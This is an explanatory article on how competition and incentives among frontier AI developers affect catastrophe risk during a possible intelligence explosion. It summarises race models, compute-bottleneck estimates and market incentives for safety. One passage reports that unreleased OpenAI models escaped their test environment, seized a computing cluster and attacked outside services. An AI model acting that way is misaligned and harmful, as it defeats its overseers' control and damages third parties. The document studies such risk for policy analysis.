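# Incentives in Advanced AI Research and the Risk of Catastrophe Near an Intelligence Explosion

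## What is an intelligence explosion, and why would incentives matter more during one?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further, so that AI capabilities rise much faster than before. Nobody knows whether one will happen, but the organisations that would set it off already exist. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other "frontier companies" develop the most capable AI models while competing for customers, investors and first place. Critics fear that this competition makes a catastrophe (loss of human control over AI, or harm on a comparable scale) more likely. Defenders of commercial research answer that companies have their own reasons to be careful, since customers avoid systems they cannot trust.

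### The feedback loop

The idea of an intelligence explosion predates the AI industry. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and people would soon be far behind. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the year 2000. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). Much of that condition is now studied in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users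 intend.

The present-day argument can start from a much weaker machine. A company trains a model, and its researchers hand it some of their work, such as writing code, fixing broken training runs and running experiments. They then get through more experiments each month, find more improvements, and build these into the next model, which can take on more of the work. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term recursive self-improvement for the end point, where the process needs no human at all. The takeoff period, which comes before and around that point, runs from AI that automates the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

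### How far the loop has gone

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 working days of AI labour for every working day of their own. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

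According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

Researchers call that kind of judgement "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, ran the experiments on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and compared how much computing time people and models needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency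 of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

There is a slower trend in the same data. If one ignores computing time and looks only at how good the final result was, models improved at a steady rate from 2023 onwards, doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also searched 540 of the models' submissions for any with a component that did not already exist in the literature, and found none. (The human experts produced none either, so the tasks may simply not call for invention.)

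For most of 2026, it was unclear whether all this was making AI as a whole progress faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted that as of August, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the difference. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the research work itself, because AI assistance does not give a company more chips or data.

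### Reasons to doubt a fast takeoff

Chips are also the main reason a takeoff might fizzle. AI research needs both thinking and computing power, and models can supply the thinking in bulk. But nobody knows whether an idea for a better training method works until someone trains a model with it, which occupies hardware for hours or weeks. If no amount of thinking can replace these experiments, the feedback loop can run only as fast as the hardware allows.

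*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a company switches between computing power and researchers when their relative prices change. If σ is above 1, better thinking can make up for scarce hardware, and an explosion on existing chips looks possible. If σ is below 1, hardware limits the process. The paper's first model gave σ = 2.58. Its second model replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, and gave σ = −0.10. That estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The same 27 data points therefore support opposite answers, depending on what counts as an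 experiment.

Ideas also get harder to find, since researchers can discover each one only once and tend to pick the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI can outrun that. In Tadepalli's model, progress feeds back into research through two channels: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of computing power. Each channel has a return, r, which is the number of doublings it yields for each doubling of cumulative research effort. With chips and staff held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

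min(r_capability, r_efficiency) > 1.

An explosion requires the returns for both capability and efficiency to exceed a threshold. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do hold back everything else. Improving capability alone means dividing the same chips among more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, the second barely above the threshold, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which could only lower that figure.

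Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

These estimates therefore put the chance of a runaway explosion between very unlikely and about even. Most of the points about incentives below require only that research move much faster than the institutions around it, which is already partly true at twice the old pace.

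### Why incentives would matter more

Suppose two companies are on the same path, one two months behind the other. At the old pace, the leader's models are two months better, and most customers would hardly notice. If research sped up tenfold at both companies, the follower would still be two months behind, but the gap would equal twenty months of progress at the old pace. The lead would become much more valuable, and so would any shortcut that protected it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written, in a passage that Whitfill and Wu quote, that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for more computing power, which could widen the gap further. Leads can also shrink, because rivals copy methods and train their own models on the leader's outputs,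 so a durable advantage is only a possibility.

When AI research speeds up, a company also loses more progress by pausing for safety. If a thorough safety test takes three months, a company that waits for the result gives up three months of progress at the old pace, but two and a half years' worth at ten times that pace. IFP recounts that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. A two-week pause is bearable today, but during a takeoff it could lose a company its lead. Mistakes would also be harder to contain, since a flawed model might by then be shaping its successor. The Decoder reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that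 alignment techniques that work now may fail once the systems are much smarter than the people supervising them.

Outsiders may also struggle to step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that the best systems improve month by month while major legislation takes years, and that leading companies have stronger systems in-house than the public can use. Outsiders who do get access see only part of the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. When METR later measured Anthropic's acceleration, the company redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that Anthropic had commissioned that study and was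 about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

In an ordinary industry, courts, regulators, customers and the press correct some of the harm that bad incentives do, usually after a delay. If the decisive choices fall within a few months and inside a few buildings, that correction comes too late, and a great deal depends on what the people in those buildings stand to gain or lose. (This cuts both ways. Good incentives would matter more too.)

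### Costs and benefits that fall on other people

Economists call a harm or benefit of a decision an externality when it falls on people other than the one who decides. A driver who speeds through a village saves two minutes and endangers everyone on the pavement. The driver could also die, which gives them some reason to slow down, but that reason accounts only for the risk to their own life.

A frontier company is in much the same position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a three-month delay would cost its owners $5 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would destroy $100 trillion of value, of which $1 trillion belongs to the owners. The delay would save the world $100 billion in expected losses, twenty times its cost. It would save the owners only $1 billion, so they would lose $4 billion on balance by waiting. Owners who are neither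 reckless nor ignorant, and who agree with everyone else about the size of the risk, can therefore still have a financial reason to press on.

The company also doesn't count the patients who would have lived if a cure had come earlier, so the externality by itself does not prove that companies go too fast. That depends on whether the uncounted harm from speed is larger than the uncounted harm from delay. The case that the danger outweighs the benefit is strongest where the harm is irreversible, because a delayed cure still arrives eventually.

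Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about AI harms in general. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many AI harms fall on third parties. Their example is non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms its victims but not the developer. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Researchers have formalized this effect in models of such races. Liability law could in principle make developers pay for the harm they cause, but Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether existing law suits AI. Liability would also fail in a true catastrophe, because no company could pay the damages.

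Safety research has a different problem. Once published, it is a public good, like a street lamp. Everyone can use it, one user leaves no less for the next, and each would rather someone else paid for it. If Anthropic finds and publishes a reliable way to detect a model that hides its aims, OpenAI and Google can use the method at once, and it works as well as before for Anthropic. Anthropic has then paid the full cost, received only part of the benefit, and helped its rivals, so one would expect companies to do too little of this work.

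AI companies still do some safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week, whereas the agents closed 97% of it for roughly $18,000 of computing, although the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. If AI makes safety research that cheap, the shortfall could shrink. But the same tools also make capability research cheaper, and companies keep more of the gains from it than from safety research.

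### Who the developers are and what they want

An AI developer can face pressure from funders or a government even if it has no shareholders. Developers take four legal forms. An ordinary company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, answers to its shareholders. A public benefit corporation is also for-profit, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's business arm, which a nonprofit foundation controls. A nonprofit has no owners and must spend any surplus on its mission, but it still has to raise money for chips. A state body, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which trained the Falcon models, answers to a government.

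The legal form determines who can claim the money and who can dismiss the directors, but it is much weaker evidence of why the people in charge want to go fast. At least four motives are easy to confuse: profit, the prestige of getting there first, power over others, and fear of what a rival would do with the lead. According to a post that Naam's host quotes above the essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that automating AI research is the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. That priority could reflect indifference to profit, but it could equally reflect a bet on far larger profits later, a bid for a position that nobody can challenge, a wish to make a historic discovery, or fear that Anthropic will do it first.

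One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what would make a developer slow down. A company that wants profit would slow down if causing harm became more expensive or caution became cheaper. A developer that acts out of fear would slow down if it could be sure its rivals were slowing down too, but one that wants power would see that as a chance to get ahead. One that wants prestige would be more likely to slow down if careful work brought the kind of credit that being first brings now.

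Decent evidence suggests that fear plays a part. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. The same article also gives a reason for suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company driven only by fear of its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all, but it could sincerely object that a state law does not bind competitors in China.

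Governments feel the same fear, even though they have no shares to sell. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." To the extent that this fear drives the pace, moving the research from a company to a public laboratory would change who owns the results, but much of the hurry would remain.

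## What do economic models say about a race in which everyone shares the danger?

A company that caused a catastrophe would suffer along with everyone else, which gives it a selfish reason to slow down. Economists have examined this incentive using simplified models of races in which each competitor cares only about its own payoff. In most of these models, the competitors still go faster than they themselves would like, even though none of them is reckless or misinformed. Under some conditions, two rivals do restrain each other without outside help. Much of the disagreement between models comes from different assumptions about what a competitor can achieve by waiting.

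### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

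A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster to it. The model doesn't specify the source of the enmity. A company that would lose its market to the winner has a high e, and so does a government that fears the winner.

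Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable anyone is, themselves included. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s·e to it, since a success is equally likely either way and only the part e depends on who gets it. Trimming also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which gives

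s = µ / (e·n),

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A high µ raises it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners buys little. With e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams are perfectly safe, while five teams have a 60% chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team wins and chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), where c is its capability, so the danger is greatest when the winner's capability is low. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its capability margin over the runner-up. The runner-up could win by setting its safety Δ lower than the leader's. It has an incentive to do this unless the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/e, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions.

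For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI research, so the model can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but not by how much.

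### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three companies during the takeoff period. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out what all three own. If they avoid catastrophe, one of them wins a large commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning it.

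Slowing down helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime, and each month of it makes every later stage about 8% less dangerous. Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole takeoff to get H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay reduces H. V is high when companies are rushing and falls as they slow down, so the outcome depends on how far V has to fall before they stop slowing down.

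Take first a common rule, meaning a limit on speed that binds every competitor at once, and suppose someone sets it to give the three companies the highest combined payoff. A month's delay costs them r, the monthly discount rate, because money later is worth less than money now. It pays them to keep slowing until

V = r.

Now let each company choose for itself, but hand out the prize by lottery so that speed wins nothing. When one of N companies speeds up, the extra danger falls on all N, and the company counts only its own part of the loss. To that company a month of delay is worth just V/N. It stops slowing when V/N = r, or

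V = Nr.

In a real contest the prize also depends on arrival. Gan writes κ for the strength of that link (a κ of 0.075 means that a month's head start improves a company's odds against a rival by nearly 8%) and π for the prize's share of everything the companies stand to own. Arriving a month sooner then gains a company κ(N − 1)π/N on top of r. Multiplying by N as before gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

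Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If three companies are level, a month's lead raises one company's chance of the prize from 33.3% to 35.0%, which is worth 2.5% of everything it expects to own. The company weighs that gain against only a third of the harm, which triples the 2.5% to 7.5%. It therefore requires 33 times as much safety benefit as the common rule does before it will accept a month's delay.

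| | Slowing stops when V reaches | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% a month | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate decisions, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each company counts all the harm it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

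The common rule in the first row is based only on the companies' own interests. Even without counting anyone else's losses, the companies would choose to take almost four times as long as they do when racing.

The 69 months should not be taken literally, because research on 0.06% of a company's chips makes progress only under Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. By the end, each company would have nearly 3,000 times the computing power it started with, and it is hard to see who would pay for that. A more modest rule, limited to delaying arrival by at most a year, gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

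### Is the contest to blame?

In Gan's model, how much of the danger is attributed to the contest depends on the order in which the problems are removed. Abolishing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each company is first made to count all the harm it adds, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and abolishing the contest afterwards contributes only 39% of the total improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

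Both figures are correct, because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives triple weight to every advantage of speed, including better odds of winning the prize. It therefore makes little sense to ask which force caused the race. This is good news for policy, since a remedy for either force would achieve a lot.

All of these percentages rest on assumed inputs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario. Instead of measuring the strength of the contest, κ, Gan assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for research and solved for the κ that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make companies race that fast despite so much danger, but it can't show that the contest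 is why real companies race.

The contest explains less when full speed is less dangerous. Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing company's threshold then drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. The contest now accounts for 69% of the improvement if one removes it first, 20% if one removes it second, and 44% on average. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, impatience and uncounted harm are enough to produce the assumed speed without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, although a takeoff at full speed ought to be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

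### When delay adds danger

Delay gives researchers more time to learn before the next stage arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangerous systems that already exist. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit from learning is 10.8% a month at racing speed and the harm from longer exposure is 2.6%. If a full-speed takeoff lasted nine months, with the same total danger in half the time, that harm would be 6.4%. If safety research discovered nothing, waiting would only prolong the exposure, so V would be negative at every speed. A racing company would not slow down, and a common rule would not require it to. A pause that halted safety research along with everything else could therefore leave people worse off than no pause.

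Requiring more safety work without limiting speed helps only to a limited extent. The White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits, roughly follows this approach. When Gan raised every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing companies responded to the lower danger by moving all their remaining computing power into research. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule.

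### One company slows down alone

Suppose only one of Gan's three companies adopts the common rule's speed. Its two rivals slow a little, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This fall is 27% of what the rule would achieve if all three companies followed it. By Gan's formula, the cautious company's chance of the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty. A less drastic cut by one company achieves a similar fraction of the benefit of all three making it. A company that cuts its research to 10% lowers the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if everyone did the same.

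Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about one company setting an example. They study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. If one company can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, rivals respond to one company's caution by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small change in one company's speed leaves the others' speed unchanged.

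The two models give more similar results for the effect of adding competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts the industry towards speed. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Those figures assume that an extra company doesn't by itself add danger. If it does, each company may do less research in response, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

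### Two rivals who can watch each other

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once and keep to it, so none can punish a rival for breaking a promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only when the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

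The companies can race, or they can practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability research so that safety work can keep up. Let λ be the constant rate of disaster that would hurt a company as much as the changing risk of an actual race. Then:

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and permanent pacing is impossible;
- if λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either pattern can sustain itself;
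- if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself and all-out racing can't.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that each company gets when both race instead of pacing. The upper limit is what a company gains by going faster when its rival's speed doesn't change.

In the middle case, λ falls between the two limits, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, λ is 0.9. Two companies that start level each earn 0.40 if both pace but only 0.345 if both race (in units of their initial profit rate), so both would prefer that they pace. Yet a company with a small lead that slows down against a rival that never does gets 0.340, slightly less than if it kept racing. At the same level of danger, the two companies could therefore end up both pacing or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

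These companies care only about profit, but they can still restrain themselves because each expects a breach to set off a race that both would regret. Faster safety research and more patient owners widen the range of conditions in which this works. But the mechanism fails when the companies stand to lose little from a disaster, even if the rest of the world would lose a great deal.

### When a bigger catastrophe deters nobody

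In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more danger favours restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players stand ready to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, succeeds with probability q and wins a prize W. Failure costs each player D, including the one who held back. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

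deploying first: qW − (1 − q)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − q)D.

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. A player prefers to go first whenever W exceeds I/q, however large D is. Yet deployment has a positive expected value only if W exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect a loss.

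With the invented values I = 1, q = 0.8 and D = 20, a player deploys for any prize above 1.25, although the gamble is worth taking only above 6.25. If D rises to 100, the second threshold rises to 26.25 and the first stays at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore only widens the range of prizes for which players deploy against their own interest.

The result assumes that holding back does not change the risk of catastrophe, because the rival deploys anyway with the same chance of failure. If waiting makes the rival wait too, or gives safety researchers time to raise q, the two catastrophe terms differ and D matters again. Tan's model fits the last days of a race, when each player is sure that the other is about to deploy, but it fits the earlier years much less well, because a slowdown by one company can still change what the others do.

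Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar trap. Above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Extra resources also make the outcome more dangerous above that number, whereas below it they can make the outcome safer because companies spend some of them on safety.

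Tan's model also applies to people who race out of concern for safety. A player who believes its own system has a better chance of success than its rival's gains a further D × (q_self − q_rival) by going first. If D is 20 and the player puts the two chances at 0.8 and 0.7, this "saviour premium" is 2, twice the cost of deployment. The player would then deploy even for a prize worth nothing, and a greater fear of catastrophe would make it more eager. If both players believe their own system has the better chance, at least one of them is wrong. A nonprofit or a government that trusted itself more than its rivals would make the same calculation as a company.

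### Knowing, hiding and sharing

The models' findings on secrecy seem to conflict, but each concerns a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, and Gan found that companies that publish everything slow down.

In Armstrong's model, a leader who learns that a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners, while one who learns that the rival is far behind feels less pressure to do so. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. Gan's figures follow the same pattern. Halving κ lowers the chance of catastrophe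 from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information lets a company check whether its rival is keeping a bargain. If a company's internal models stay hidden for a time L before release, it can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). When the danger is moderate, companies can sustain pacing only if L is short enough. They could shorten L by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal research. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no bargain to check, so openness can't help them in this way, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy might hinder an agreement.

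Gan considers what happens if every company publishes each advance in capabilities immediately. A company that discovers a faster method can't get ahead, because its rivals receive the method at the same moment. Its research also brings everyone closer to both the danger and the finish, in equal proportion, so it no longer gains from speed while others bear most of the harm. This removes both causes of excessive speed, and the companies stop slowing at V = r, just as they would under a common rule.

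Real publication falls well short of that, because companies release findings late and keep some to themselves. Whatever they publish also reaches rivals abroad, whom Gan's model leaves out. Partial publication might even increase the danger. If companies published this year's methods but kept next year's private, their capabilities would become equal while the reward for the next shortcut remained. In Armstrong's model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the danger is greatest if those capabilities are equal.

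### People in a simulated race

Real people may not behave like the competitors in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, while a single round paid at most 2.4 units.

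The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, the share of Unsafe choices was 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4% respectively. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. The researchers added the 10% group later. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

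A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Four of the statistical models include a player's position in the race, and only one of them shows a significant tendency for players to be more careful when ahead, and only after a round in which both had played Safe. The two simplest models show a slight tendency in the opposite direction. All of these patterns come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their original predictions failed.

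Since the setback hit only the winner, the experiment provides little evidence about shared danger. It does suggest that people often match a rival's haste or caution. If company leaders behave similarly, Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which either haste or caution can sustain itself, may describe them fairly well.

### What delay costs everyone else

Gan's common rule leaves out gains and losses to the rest of the world, so even a perfect agreement among the companies could be too slow or too fast for everyone else. Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) weighs economic growth against existential risk, and Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers timing from the point of view of people already alive. Delay can be deadly for them if AI would have prevented some of the deaths that occur in the meantime.

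A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Suppose that a year's delay costs everyone a tenth of a year's income. On Jones's valuation, removing about 0.1 percentage points of the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone would make up for that loss. If safe AI would also have halved that year's death rate, which is a little under 1% worldwide, the delay would have to remove roughly another 0.4 points. The total is about 0.5 points for a year's delay, or 0.04 for a month's.

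In Gan's scenario with a 25% risk at full speed, the first month of slowing down lowers the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. Even if the risk at full speed were only 5%, that month would lower it by about 0.3 points. On these figures, some delay is easily worthwhile for people alive today, without counting future generations.

The conclusion depends on Gan's assumption about how quickly safety researchers learn. If they learned nothing in the extra months, each of those months would be a loss. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI would greatly lengthen human life, which would make both dying while waiting and a catastrophe greater losses. In most of the scenarios in Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified, and if that spending were effective, it would reduce the need to wait.

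## When does the pursuit of profit make AI research safer?

In the race models above, caution slows a company down and earns it nothing from customers. But real companies have to sell something, and buyers dislike products that embarrass them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, notes that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome of competition. Defenders of commercial research go further and argue that customers pay for safe models, that the revenue funds safety research, that public use exposes faults, and that rivals copy whoever does best. These claims all have some merit, though mostly for harms that a customer would notice.

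### Customers who pay for safety

Dario Amodei told Fortune's AI editor, "Businesses value trust and reliability." Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Salesforce's clients in finance and health care pushed it towards Anthropic because they considered Anthropic's model more secure. According to figures both companies gave investors in 2025, Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from businesses building on its models, while the much larger OpenAI earned $2.9 billion. But Kahn attributes most of Anthropic's success to better performance, especially at coding, so the sales figures don't show how much customers paid for safety.

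Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out what such customers would pay for. Several travel agencies, say, use the same provider's model as a chatbot. Now and then the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. An agency's cost per unit of sales is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the provider's safety training and k is the agency's own, both measured in training examples. The term a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when training is minimal, and β determines how fast more training reduces that extra cost. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training suits each agency less well than the agency's own.

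The provider invests in safety because the agencies will pay for it, even though an accident causes the provider no direct loss. Each agency bargains with the provider over the gain from using the model, and the provider gets a share φ of that gain. If safer training saves an agency $10 million and φ is 0.5, the provider can raise its flat fee by $5 million. The provider trains the model once and collects from every agency, so investing in safety is more profitable when it has more clients.

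Competition among the agencies strengthens their own incentive. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take bookings from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing when bookings move from one agency to another, but the agency that wins them does. Compared with agencies that set their safety spending jointly to maximise the industry's profits, each competing agency therefore values a cost reduction more, by a factor of

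(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ = 0.8, the factor is 3.7. If β = 1 and the agencies do some of the training themselves, the formulas give 1.9 times as much safety training as the industry would choose jointly. That is even 9% more than the level that is best for the industry and its consumers together. If the services are less alike (γ = 0.5), the agencies still do 1.5 times as much as the industry would choose, but 3% less than the joint optimum. Adding more agencies isn't always an improvement, because a crowded market leaves each one with lower profits and less reason to spend.

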